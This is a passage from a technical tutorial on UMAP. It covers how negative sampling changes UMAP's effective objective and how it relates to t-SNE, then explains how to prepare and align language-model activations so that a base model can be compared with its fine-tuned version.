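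### The objective UMAP follows in practice

Negative sampling does more than save time. It changes what UMAP optimises, and Damrich and Hamprecht worked out by how much. In the stated objective, the push between two points has a weight of $1 - w_{ij}$, which is 1 for nearly all pairs because most pairs have no link. But if UMAP draws only $m = 5$ random points each time it uses a link, any particular pair rarely comes up. They found that the effective weight of the push is

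$$\frac{(d_i + d_j)\,m}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $d_i$ is the sum of the weights on point $i$'s links. That sum is usually close to $\log_2 k$, or about 3.9 for the default $k$. With 50,000 points, the push therefore has a weight of about 0.0004 instead of 1.

Damrich and Hamprecht checked this on real data, using measurements of gene activity in 86,024 cells of the worm *C. elegans*. Under the published loss, the average push on a pair should have been 0.9999, but the largest push any pair received was 0.0043. As UMAP ran, the loss they had derived fell, while the published loss rose for much of the run.

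With so little repulsion, the best similarity for a linked pair is no longer $w_{ij}$. It becomes

$$q^*_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + (d_i+d_j)\,m/(2n)},$$

which is 0 for pairs without a link and close to 1 for nearly all pairs with one. In the worked example, the four weights ran from 1 down to 0.16. If that point belonged to a dataset of 50,000, and none of its neighbours linked back to it, the four target similarities would all be above 0.998. UMAP still uses strong links more often than weak ones, but it tries to bring the points in both kinds of pair almost on top of each other.

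If so, scrambling the weights should hardly change the map as long as the links stay the same. Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the weights in the worm data, so that the most distant of the 30 neighbours had the strongest link and the nearest had the weakest. The map looked much the same, and they thought it was slightly better. This is strong evidence that the map depends mainly on which points are linked, and that the choice of $\rho$ and $\sigma$ contributes little. The loss of absolute scale doesn't depend on the weights either, since multiplying every distance by ten leaves each point's list of neighbours unchanged.

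They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points scattered evenly over a flat, two-dimensional ring, starting from the correct layout. Although no change was needed, UMAP squeezed the width of the ring almost to a line. When the same ring was one of twenty, placed too far apart to share any links, its width collapsed completely. The $n$ in the formula explains the difference. With more points elsewhere, a random draw hits the same ring less often, so the push within it weakens. A map of a subsample can therefore look different from a map of the full dataset even where the links are the same.

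The weak repulsion is probably also why UMAP works at all. If UMAP followed its published objective, repulsion would dominate. For the single ring, Damrich and Hamprecht calculated that moving all the points far apart would give a lower loss under that objective (about 63,000) than UMAP's map does (about 70,000). They suggest that UMAP works because negative sampling happens to roughly balance total attraction and total repulsion, though they call this explanation tentative.

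### Relation to t-SNE

Before UMAP, the usual method for maps of this kind was t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). It also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, using a similar curve in which $a$ and $b$ are both 1. But t-SNE normalises its similarities, dividing each one by the total over all pairs. In *ActUp*, Draganov, Jørgensen and colleagues (2023) put both methods into one program and switched their differences on and off separately. Changing the normalisation was enough to turn one method's maps into the other's, while details such as subtracting $\rho$ or the values of $a$ and $b$ had little effect.

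Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with Contrastive Learning*, explain this through negative sampling. In their analysis, UMAP behaves roughly as if it also divided the similarities by a total, but its total is fixed and much larger than t-SNE's. UMAP's total is the number of pairs divided by $m$, which is about 250 million for 50,000 points. The total in t-SNE is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points, or 2.5 to 5 million here. Because UMAP's divisor is larger, the similarities must also be larger to compensate, so linked points move closer together and form tighter clusters than in t-SNE.

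Damrich and colleagues then varied the constant and got a continuous series of maps from the same data. With a small constant, the clusters spread out and overlapped. As the constant grew, they shrank, separated and eventually began to merge. The constant has nothing to do with the data, yet it partly determines how compact the clusters look and how much white space lies between them.

### How much the layout owes to the start

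UMAP's reputation for showing large-scale structure better than t-SNE seems to come from its starting layout. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, sampled 7,000 points from a circle with a little noise. UMAP recovered the circle when it started from a spectral layout, but produced a tangled web with several tears when it started from random positions.

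Kobak and Linderman then repeated a comparison by Becht and colleagues, who had concluded that UMAP preserved global structure better than t-SNE and gave more consistent maps. Becht and colleagues had run UMAP from a spectral start and t-SNE from a random one. Kobak and Linderman added UMAP from a random start and t-SNE from a start based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. The table gives their results for three single-cell datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells each. The first score is the correlation between distances in the full space and distances on the map. The second measures how well maps of random subsamples agree with the map of the whole dataset.

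| Method and start | Distances preserved | Agreement between maps |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

The starting layout matters much more than the choice of method. Even with a good starting layout, the correlation for the third dataset is only about 0.3, so the distances between far-apart points on a map can be a poor guide to the real distances.

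Yang (2026), in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, offers a mathematical reason why the later steps mostly refine the spectral layout locally and leave its overall arrangement in place. When linked points are very close together on the map, the pulling part of UMAP's objective is approximately the sum of squared link lengths that the spectral layout minimises. The match is exact only if a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve replaces UMAP's own, so the explanation is approximate for ordinary UMAP.

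A chosen starting layout could impose structure that isn't in the data. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) argues that random starts are worse in this respect, because the arrangement of the clusters then often depends on the seed. This argument is convincing, since a spectral or PCA layout at least comes from the data, but it also means that a reader who draws conclusions from which clusters lie near each other is relying largely on the starting layout.

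### What survives and what doesn't

UMAP preserves which points are near each other, as well as two dimensions allow, and discards nearly all other information about distance. At the default setting, it treats a point's 50th-nearest neighbour and the most distant point in the dataset the same way, unless one of them has the point among its own nearest neighbours. It links neither to the point and pushes both away if they come up in the random draw. Rotating, shifting or enlarging the whole dataset also leaves the graph unchanged, as long as we use Euclidean distance.

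Parts of a dataset can also move without changing the graph. Suppose a group of points have all their nearest neighbours within the group, and no point outside has any of them on its list. We could move the group ten times further from the rest, or double every distance within it, and every weight would stay the same as long as the neighbour lists did. No link connects the group to the other points, so the graph contains no information about how far away it is. The gap on the map then depends mainly on where the starting layout put the group and how strongly the random pushes drove it away.

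## Which activations should be compared, and how should they be prepared?

The choice of text, tokens, layer and scaling affects UMAP's neighbour lists, and so the whole map. A poor choice can separate models that process text in the same way, or hide real differences between models.

### Text

Activations can be matched in pairs only if both models are run on the same text. If each model instead answers 1,000 questions in its own words, the chat model might write tidy lists while the base model rambles. Their activations will probably form separate clouds on the map, but the activations of two copies of a single model would separate too if one copy were given the lists and the other the rambling text.

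*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) has a version of this problem in its comparison of methods for detecting false answers. Simple classifiers read the model's activations on answers supplied by a benchmark, while the other methods measured how much the model's own freely generated answers varied. The classifiers scored between 0.904 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance, and the other methods never scored above 0.541. Aiersilan attributes the low scores to the set-up, since how much a model's own answers vary has little to do with whether a supplied answer is true.

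Fixed text can also miss what fine-tuning changed. If it only changed how a model responds to personal questions, encyclopedia articles may not reveal the difference. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a mixture of web and chat data to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To study the models' own writing without losing the matched pairs, we can have each model generate a set of texts, then run both models on both sets. We can then compare the two models on the same set to isolate the effect of the model, or compare one model's activations across the two sets to isolate the effect of the text.

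Chat models expect a template, a set of marker tokens around each message. Either both models should get the template or neither should, because giving it only to the chat model changes the context of every later token, and even two identical models would then produce different activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that some features specific to the chat model concern the template tokens, so leaving the template out can hide those features. Two maps are therefore worth drawing, one with the template and one without.

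### Tokens, layers and numbers of points

The last token is a common choice because only its activation can depend on the whole text. But each text then gives a single point, and if every text ends in a full stop, every point on the map is the activation at a full stop.

Averaging over a text's tokens also gives one point per text, but opposite movements within the text cancel out, and one very long activation can dominate the result. In an average of 99 activations of length 10 and one of length 10,000, the long one contributes 100 and the other 99 together contribute at most 9.9.

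Using the activations at every token keeps the detail, but long texts then contribute more points than short ones. Sampling the same number of random token positions from each text avoids this.

Mixing layers causes a different problem, because activation vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the residual stream grows whenever a layer's update points partly in the same direction as the existing stream. A post in ICLR Blogposts measured a gradual rise in both GPT-2 and LLaMa, with a jump in the last block. The long activations of the later layers dominated PCA maps of all layers together. The researchers therefore rescaled every activation to the same length, and the maps still showed a clear progression from layer to layer. A modest difference between two models at one layer would be easy to miss on such a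 map.

It is better to draw a separate map for each of several layers, because the most useful depth varies by model. On natural-language tests, Aiersilan's classifiers worked best at blocks 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, but at blocks 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen.

Each model should also contribute the same number of points. Suppose one contributes 45,000 and the other 5,000, and the two clouds have the same distribution. About 90% of any point's neighbours will still come from the larger cloud. At UMAP's default setting, a point then has an average of 1.4 neighbours from the smaller cloud, so that cloud will look sparse regardless of how the models differ. Sampling matched pairs instead of single points keeps the numbers equal.

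### The first-token effect

In many transformers, the activation at the first token is enormous throughout the middle layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest entry in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The extreme values occurred in the same two of the 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and lasted until layer 30. Setting four of them to zero wrecked the model, but replacing them with their average values made almost no difference, so they act like constants and carry very little information about the text.

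Some models also take a beginning-of-sequence marker, a special token at the start of every input. Nothing comes before it, so its activation is the same vector in every text.

Even one such vector can distort a whole table of activations. Let $M$ be its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other activations. A theorem by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, implies that a single direction then accounts for at least

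$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

of the total squared length. With one activation of length 1,000 and 1,023 of length 10, that is 91%. If we run PCA on this table, the first component mostly describes one token.

Dropping the first position often solves the problem, but not always. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that dropping it cut the top direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left the share at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. We should therefore also drop any later token whose activation vector is extremely long in either model, from both tables so that the rows still match.

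A prefix given to only one model can move the massive values to a different token. *House of Cards* (2024) found these values at the first full stop in Mistral-7B, but when the input started with a beginning-of-sequence marker, they appeared at the marker instead. If only one of two identical models got the marker, comparing them at the full stop would pair a giant activation with an ordinary one.

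Fine-tuning usually changes the effect very little. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the massive values had much the same sizes and positions in instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral, although in Mixtral-8x7B they disappeared from line breaks. The architecture can matter more. Attention heads concentrate heavily on tokens with massive values, and *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) describes a gate on the attention output that cuts attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In their experiments, the gate also made the first token much less dominant in the activations. Qwen3-Next uses this gate, so it makes sense to plot activation length against position before deciding what to drop.

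Choosing a very early or late layer can avoid the effect altogether. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the massive values in Qwen3 8B enter at block 14 of 72, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign.

### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions have extreme values for most tokens. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports between 4 and 38 of them among the several thousand dimensions in the last layer of each of eight models. In most of the models, these dimensions push predictions towards common words such as "the". Setting them to zero lowered Pythia-12B's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%.

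One such dimension can dominate a distance measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined the last layer of XLNet, an older language model, where one dimension averaged 180 and the others averaged about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. After they deleted that dimension, the cosine similarities between random pairs of tokens explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original similarities, so different pairs now mostly ranked as the most alike. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

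Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the dimensions that dominate similarity don't dominate the model's predictions to the same degree. That is a good reason to reduce their weight, but the Pythia result is a good reason not to delete them. Standardisation is a compromise that subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every dimension has the same spread. After standardisation, cosine similarities matched human judgements of word similarity more closely.

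### Distance and scaling

To standardise activations from two models, we have to decide which mean and standard deviation to use. Suppose one dimension has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the base model, and a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 in the fine-tuned model. A token has the value 12 in the base model and 20 in the fine-tuned model. If we standardise each model separately, both values become 1 and the difference disappears. If we use the pooled statistics of both models (a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 4.36), the values become −0.23 and 1.61.

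Per-model standardisation removes the mean offset and any change in the spread of a dimension, while shared standardisation keeps both. Whitening also removes the correlations between dimensions. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) whitens each model's activations separately to build a common interface between models. Discarding differences helps for that purpose, but not when we want to see them.

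Another question is whether length should count. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that in models that normalise before each component, the next layer's computation depends far more on an activation's direction than on its length. This favours cosine distance. Rescaling every activation to length 1 has the same effect, because then

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b),$$

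and Euclidean and cosine distance give identical neighbour lists.

But ignoring length can hide a real change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that activations were longer in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version. If that were the only change, a map made with cosine distance would not show it. A milder option is to multiply all of one model's activations by a single number. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this to give two models the same median length, which preserves differences between individual tokens.

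| Preparation | Differences between the models that it removes |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance, or one length for every activation | Length, token by token |
| One scaling factor per model | Typical length only |
| Shared standardisation | None, though it changes how much each dimension counts |
| Per-model standardisation | Mean offset, and the spread of each dimension |
| Per-model whitening | The same, plus correlations between dimensions |

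Cosine distance doesn't remove the first-token effect. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the giant first-token activations in Qwen3-4B point in nearly the same direction whatever the input, so they would still form a tight, separate clump on a map made with cosine distance.

### A study of GPT-2 and LLaMa

The ICLR Blogposts study compared GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, although it drew a separate map for each model. It ran them on books published before 1919, using 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa. (The study lists the first model as GPT-2 Large but gives it 12 blocks, which is the number in GPT-2 Small.) Every LLaMa passage began with a beginning-of-sequence marker, as in that model's training. The study then used PCA, without subtracting the mean, to reduce the LLaMa vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512,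 but did not reduce the GPT-2 vectors.

For the UMAP maps, they used the attention and MLP outputs from the middle blocks, taken before these are added to the residual stream. They left out the first token and used cosine distance. LLaMa alone produced about 5.8 million vectors, too many for UMAP, so they fitted each map on a random 100,000 and then placed a different random 500,000 on it. Attention and MLP outputs occupied separate regions in every run, for both models.

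The GPT-2 maps were very stable from run to run. The LLaMa maps sometimes had a few far-off outliers that squeezed everything else into a small area. Three of the six runs shown have this problem, one severely. Many fits on 100,000 points had no outliers, but fits on 500,000 nearly always had extreme ones. On a map of two models, this squeezing could make separate clouds look merged.

The researchers checked 15 of the 64 passages to trace the outliers in one map. One passage contained a single outlier, the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in a recipe book. Another contained 137, all from the attention part of block 19 and all on characters such as "|". The pancake outlier and a "|" outlier had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, yet UMAP placed them almost on top of each other. Unusually long vectors couldn't be the cause, because cosine distance ignores length, and none of the vectors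 was so short that its direction was meaningless. The researchers spent a full day adjusting UMAP's settings without solving the problem.

They suspected that a few rare vectors cause the squeezing and that a larger sample is more likely to include them, but they weren't convinced. Another possible explanation is the neighbour graph. A sample of 100,000 would include two or three of the 137 similar outliers on average. Most of their neighbours would be in the main cloud, which would keep them close to it. A sample of 500,000 would include about 12, enough for most of their neighbours to be other outliers, so the group could separate from the main cloud.

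PCA could also hide a difference between two models, because fine-tuning may change the activations along a direction with too little variance for PCA to keep. The researchers report that PCA has minimal impact on their results, but they were looking for a large difference between two kinds of component.

### A default for matched comparisons

For a base model and its fine-tuned version, these settings are a reasonable start:

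| Choice | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The same web and chat texts for both | Keeps matched pairs and covers more behaviour |
| Template and markers | Identical for both | A prefix changes every later activation |
| Tokens | Equal random sample from each text | Stops long texts from dominating |
| Exclusions | First position, and extreme lengths in either model | These are nearly constant and distort the scaling |
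| Layer | One per map, at several depths chosen in advance | Depth would otherwise dominate |
| Number | Up to 50,000 pairs | Equal clouds, and a total no larger than the more stable LLaMa fits |
| Length | The same for every activation | Close to what the next layer receives |
| Standardisation | Shared | Restrains outlier dimensions but keeps the mean offset |
| Distance | Euclidean | Length is already equal, so cosine would discard more |
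| PCA first | No, if memory allows | Small differences may lie in the discarded directions |

The exclusions come first because even a few massive values inflate a dimension's standard deviation. If one token in 1,000 has the value 2,000 and the rest vary by about 1, the standard deviation is about 63, and dividing by it almost erases the ordinary variation. Rescaling the lengths comes before standardisation because standardisation moves the origin, after which an activation and a longer copy of it no longer point the same way. Since rescaling removes any difference in length, each model's median length before rescaling belongs in the map's caption.

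## How can two sets of activations be given one set of map coordinates?

After preparation, we have two tables with matching rows, $A$ from the base model and $B$ from the fine-tuned one. UMAP turns one table into one map. We can include the second table in several ways, and the distance between a blue point and an orange one means something different in each.

The pooled fit, fit-and-transform and parametric UMAP compare activations across the two models directly, so they only make sense if the models' activations share a coordinate system. Procrustes alignment of finished maps, a shared starting layout and AlignedUMAP use a separate neighbour graph for each model, so they work even if one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's. But they can't show a difference between the models' mean activations, because shifting all of a model's activations by the same vector doesn't change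 the Euclidean distances used to build its graph.

For the thin disc described earlier, a pooled fit may separate the lifted copy from the original, and would mix the turned copy with the original. AlignedUMAP would draw either copy in the same place as the original, with matched points together, because lifting or turning the disc doesn't change any point's neighbours.

### Pooled fit

A pooled fit stacks $B$ underneath $A$ and runs UMAP once on the combined table. With 50,000 matched pairs, the table has 100,000 rows. The first 50,000 points on the map come from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model, and we colour them by model.

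UMAP isn't given the colours or the matching. It links $a_i$ to $b_i$ only if one is among the other's nearest neighbours in the pool. By default, a point's nearest neighbours are the 14 other points closest to it. If $b_i$ is the 20th-closest of the 99,999 other points to $a_i$, it isn't one of $a_i$'s nearest neighbours, even though it is closer than almost all the other points.

A blue and an orange point that are close together on the map are usually neighbours in the full space or have neighbours in common. A large distance means that few links connect their surroundings, but it doesn't measure how far apart the activations are.

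In *Joint t-SNE for Comparable Projections of Multiple High-Dimensional Datasets* (2021), Wang, Chen and colleagues describe pooling as a common workaround in bioinformatics, where researchers colour the points by dataset or draw lines between points for the same item. They object that every extra dataset adds a full set of points, cluttering the map and slowing the calculation. The effect is modest for two models, but 20 checkpoints would mean a million points.

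### Fit-and-transform

The fit-and-transform method makes a map of the base model alone and then places the fine-tuned model's activations on it:

1. Fit UMAP on $A$ and keep the finished map.
2. For each row of $B$, find the nearest neighbours among the rows of $A$ and convert the distances into weights.
3. Start the new point at the weighted average of those neighbours' map positions.
4. Refine the new points' positions with the usual pulls and pushes, while the base model's points stay fixed.

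The documentation of uwot's *umap_transform*, part of a version of UMAP for the R language, describes the weighted average in step 3. Suppose a new activation has three neighbours at map positions $(2, 1)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(10, 6)$, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new point starts at

$$0.5\,(2, 1) + 0.3\,(3, 1) + 0.2\,(10, 6) = (3.9,\ 2.0).$$

An activation whose three neighbours are in different clusters can start in the white space between those clusters, where none of the neighbours is. Step 4 then moves the activation while the reference map stays fixed, according to comments in Debian's copy of the umap-learn code.

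An orange point's position therefore shows which base activations it most resembles. If $b_i$ lands far from $a_i$, its nearest base activations are in a different part of the map from $a_i$. The distance between two orange points is harder to interpret because the method draws no links among the new points. Two orange points that resemble similar base activations land close together even if they are far apart in the full space. The result also depends on which model comes first, so a second map with the roles reversed is worth making.

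This method was originally meant for adding new data to an existing map, not for comparing two models. umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with UMAP* gives the example of a classifier trained on map coordinates, which needs coordinates for any new data it classifies. The method works well when the new data resemble the old, but a fine-tuned model may produce activations unlike any of the base model's.

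umap-learn's *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP* shows what can happen then. It fits UMAP on 26,995 MNIST digits with every 2 removed, then places 30,000 digits that include 2s on the map. The familiar digits land where they should. Many of the 2s land on top of other digits, and some are scattered in between. If a fine-tuned model had a similarly new group of activations, the map could hide it among the old ones.

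### Parametric UMAP

Ordinary UMAP adjusts the position of each point directly. Parametric UMAP has the same objective but trains a neural network that takes an activation and outputs two map coordinates. Once the network is trained, we can apply it to any activation of the right width, from either model.

If we train the network on $A$ and apply it to $B$, it maps both models' activations with the same fixed function, so identical activations always get identical positions. The distance between the two models' points then reflects how much the network's output changes between the two activations. For activations unlike those in the training data, the network has to extrapolate. In the test with the missing 2s, it did about as badly as ordinary UMAP.

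Training on both tables avoids the extrapolation and makes the method a variant of the pooled fit. An intermediate option is to train on the base model's data first, then continue training with the fine-tuned model's data. The map may drift as training continues, so umap-learn adds landmarks, which are old points with a penalty for moving away from their earlier positions. The umap-learn example uses 1% of the original digits as landmarks, about 270 images, with a penalty weight of 0.01. After retraining, the 2s form a clear cluster and the other digits stay roughly where they were.

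For two models, the landmarks would be a sample of base activations. They keep the base map recognisable while allowing new regions to appear. The documentation recommends checking that the loss returns to about its earlier level, since a much higher loss would mean the landmarks are distorting the map. It also suggests capping the penalty so that a landmark can move if its old position no longer fits.

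### Why two separate maps have no common axes

If we ran UMAP on $A$ and $B$ separately, positions on the two maps would not be comparable. UMAP's objective depends only on distances between points within one map, and rotating, flipping or sliding a finished map changes none of those distances. A cluster could therefore appear at the top left of one map and the bottom right of the other even if fine-tuning had not moved it.

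Overlaying two separately made maps doesn't help, because the distance between a point on one and a point on the other isn't meaningful. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Unsupervised Manifold Alignment with Joint Multidimensional Scaling* about multidimensional scaling, an older method that tries to reproduce all the distances in a dataset.

The clusters can also change places within a map. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *2-MAP* that UMAP may have several equally good ways to arrange the same clusters. Different software versions could add to the variation. According to a warning in the current source code of umap-learn, a future release will change the default neighbour search, starting layout and optimisation. Both maps should therefore use the same version and settings.

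### Joining finished maps with Procrustes

We fit a separate map for each model, then use Procrustes alignment to remove the arbitrary rotation, reflection and shift between them. It moves one map as a whole to bring the matched points as close together as possible. This is the same calculation used earlier in the full space, but in two dimensions and usually with a change of scale. It fits only an angle, two shifts, a scale and a choice of mirror image, so overfitting is hardly a concern with thousands of pairs.

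Simple adjustments such as rotation can't undo a rearrangement of clusters. Wang and colleagues created five clusters in 100 dimensions and moved one of them. On separate t-SNE maps of the data before and after the move, that cluster went from the bottom right to the top. Rotating the later map could bring it back, but two clusters that hadn't moved in the data would then be in the wrong places.

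The distance that remains between matched points is thus a mixture of real changes in their neighbours and chance differences between the two runs. *Manifold-aligned Neighbor Embedding* (Islam and Fleischer, 2022) reports an experiment that shows the chance differences almost in isolation. Islam and Fleischer randomly split 60,000 pictures of clothing into two sets of 25,000 and a shared set of 10,000, then made a separate UMAP map of each set of 25,000 together with the shared pictures. After the best possible Procrustes alignment, the positions of the shared pictures in the two maps still differed, with a remaining distance of 0.0323.

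Before attributing a remaining distance to fine-tuning, we should map the base model's activations twice with different random seeds, align the two maps, and measure the distance between each activation's two positions.

### Starting the second map from the first

Another way to keep the maps comparable is to use the base model's finished map as the starting layout for the fine-tuned model's map. Each $b_i$ starts where $a_i$ ended, and UMAP then moves it according to the fine-tuned model's graph. The R package umap, for example, accepts a table of starting coordinates in its `init` setting.

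If a point moves far from its starting position, its new neighbours have probably pulled it there, although random pushes can also move whole groups. Staying in place is weaker evidence that nothing changed, since two unlinked clusters may remain side by side only because the first map put them there.

A common starting point doesn't guarantee a close match either. Wang and colleagues tested a cruder version by starting separate t-SNE runs from the same random layout. They measured how much the arrangement of points changed within clusters whose structure was known to be the same. On the five-cluster data, the common start reduced this error only from 1,972 to 1,468. A finished map should be a better start than a random layout, but nothing keeps matched points close together once the run begins.

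### AlignedUMAP

AlignedUMAP, a part of the umap-learn library, makes both maps at once and penalises distance between matched points throughout. umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP* says that this generally gives better alignment than Procrustes or a shared start. Its inputs are a list of datasets and, for each consecutive pair of datasets, a relation dictionary that gives the matching row numbers. For a base and fine-tuned model run on the same tokens, row 0 matches row 0, row 1 matches row 1, and so on:

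```python
# A: base activations; B: fine-tuned activations
# Both have n rows, in the same token order.
same_token = {i: i for i in range(n)}

mapper = umap.AlignedUMAP(
    n_neighbors=15,
    alignment_regularisation=0.01,
    random_state=0,
).fit([A, B], relations=[same_token])

base_map = mapper.embeddings_[0]
tuned_map = mapper.embeddings_[1]
```

We can then plot both maps on the same axes and draw a line from `base_map[i]` to `tuned_map[i]` for a sample of tokens.

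The dictionary can also match only some of the points. umap-learn's *AlignedUMAP for Time Varying Data* maps the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives across several decades, matching only those who appear in consecutive periods. With two models, we could match some tokens and check whether each unmatched token's two activations still end up close together.

The setting `alignment_regularisation` controls the strength of the penalty. According to umap-learn, a larger value keeps matched points closer together but reduces the quality of each map, while a smaller value lets each map follow its own data. The default is 0.01. The voting example uses 0.1 because the records change a lot from year to year, and a digits example uses 0.001. CZ Biohub's *grassp.tl.aligned_umap*, a wrapper for datasets with the same observations, uses 0.002. These values span a factor of 100,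 and there is no obvious reason any of them should suit language-model activations.

The setting `alignment_window_size` controls how many datasets before and after each one are used to align it, so it matters only with three or more datasets. The user supplies relations between neighbouring datasets, and the software chains them together. With ten checkpoints and a window of 2, the map of checkpoint 5 aligns with those of checkpoints 3, 4, 6 and 7.

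The distance between matched points on these maps is a compromise between the two models' neighbour graphs and the penalty, not an estimate of the displacement $\delta_i$. A long line means the graphs pulled the points apart strongly enough to overcome the penalty, but a short line may mean either that the graphs agree or that the penalty is strong enough to hide a disagreement. Comparing maps at several penalty strengths helps distinguish these two explanations.

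The penalty also lets the fine-tuned model influence the map of the base model. Wang and colleagues observed this with Dynamic t-SNE, an earlier method that similarly computes all its maps together. In the five-cluster data, the first map showed one cluster far from the others before it had moved in the data, because the joint calculation carried its later movement back into that map. An ordinary UMAP map of the base model is therefore useful alongside an aligned pair.

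Alignment can leave the quality of each map almost unchanged when the datasets are similar. In the clothing experiment, AlignedUMAP reduced the remaining distance between shared pictures from 0.0323 to 0.0013. Trustworthiness, a score of up to 1 for the extent to which neighbours on the map are also close in the full space, fell only from 0.9776 to 0.9771 for one map and from 0.9779 to 0.9775 for the other. But random samples from one collection are about the easiest case, and the activations of two models may differ far more.

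Islam and Fleischer went further and required each shared picture to have exactly the same position on both maps. This would be useless for comparing models if every token were a matched pair, because all the pairs would coincide whatever the activations were. It could work if only some tokens were used as anchors. In their tests, 100 or 1,000 shared pictures were too few to align the finer structure, but 5,000 were enough.

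AlignedUMAP has an `update` method for adding another dataset, such as a later checkpoint. It aligns the new map with the earlier ones, but according to the umap-learn documentation, the results are worse than those from fitting all the datasets together, because the earlier maps can't be adjusted to fit the new data.

### Choosing the strength of alignment

Liu and colleagues built 2-MAP to choose the penalty automatically. It minimises

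$$C = C_A + C_B + \alpha \sum_i \lVert y_i^A - y_i^B \rVert,$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the ordinary UMAP losses, $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are the map positions of a matched pair, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the alignment. To set $\alpha$, 2-MAP first runs ordinary UMAP ten times from random starts and records the average loss and its standard deviation. It then makes an aligned pair with $\alpha = 0.1$. If the loss is more than one standard deviation above the average, it divides $\alpha$ by ten and tries again.

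For this check, Liu and colleagues include only linked pairs of points in the loss. UMAP can always lower the full loss slightly by pushing unconnected clusters further apart, so a map could score better merely because its optimization had progressed further.

They tested the rule on two unrelated 100-dimensional datasets, one with four round clusters and the other with a long random path. The rule allowed only very small values of $\alpha$, and the maps remained unaligned. When they forced $\alpha$ up to 0.01, the maps no longer represented the data accurately. Such datasets should stay unaligned, since a forced match would be false.

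The method also produced useful comparisons, including one between two sets of word vectors: GloVe, trained on text alone, and ViCo, trained on text and images. On the aligned maps, Liu and colleagues quickly noticed a place where GloVe mixed words for food and animals, including "chicken", "lamb" and "fish", while ViCo kept the two groups apart.

In another test, they compared two layers of an image network trained to distinguish car models. The maps aligned well for the training images but not for the validation images, where the layers differed too much.

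The threshold is probably lenient, though, because it comes from random starts. An aligned map could pass the test and still be worse than a map from UMAP's usual spectral start.

### Aligning only the parts that stayed the same

A uniform penalty pulls on every matched pair, including those that have moved to a new cluster. Joint t-SNE instead applies the penalty mainly where the neighbours have stayed the same. It first computes a similarity for each item,

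$$S_i = \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}\,\cos(f_i^A, f_i^B).$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the item's nearest neighbours in the two datasets. The vectors $f_i^A$ and $f_i^B$ count small patterns of links around the item, such as triangles. If an item has no neighbours in common between the two datasets, its similarity is 0, even if the links around it form the same patterns in both.

Joint t-SNE then makes an ordinary map of the first dataset and leaves it fixed. While making the second map, it adds the penalty

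$$\frac{\gamma}{M}\sum_{i \ne j} S_i S_j\,\big\lVert (y_i^A - y_j^A) - (y_i^B - y_j^B)\big\rVert^2,$$

summed over the $M$ links that appear in both graphs, with $\gamma$ as the strength. This preserves the direction and distance from one neighbour to another, rather than the absolute position of either. If each of two linked items keeps two of its three neighbours and the patterns match, each similarity is 0.67 and their link gets a weight of 0.44. If one of them has lost all its old neighbours, the weight is 0. Sliding the whole second map sideways costs nothing, so an overall gap between the maps has no meaning.

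In the five-cluster test, Wang and colleagues later moved two clusters to overlap completely. Joint t-SNE showed the full overlap, but Dynamic t-SNE, which penalises any movement, showed only part of it. The error within unchanged clusters was 14 for Joint t-SNE and 30 for Dynamic t-SNE, compared with 1,972 for separate maps. This comparison somewhat favours Joint t-SNE, because the formula for the error is almost the same as the one for Joint t-SNE's penalty.

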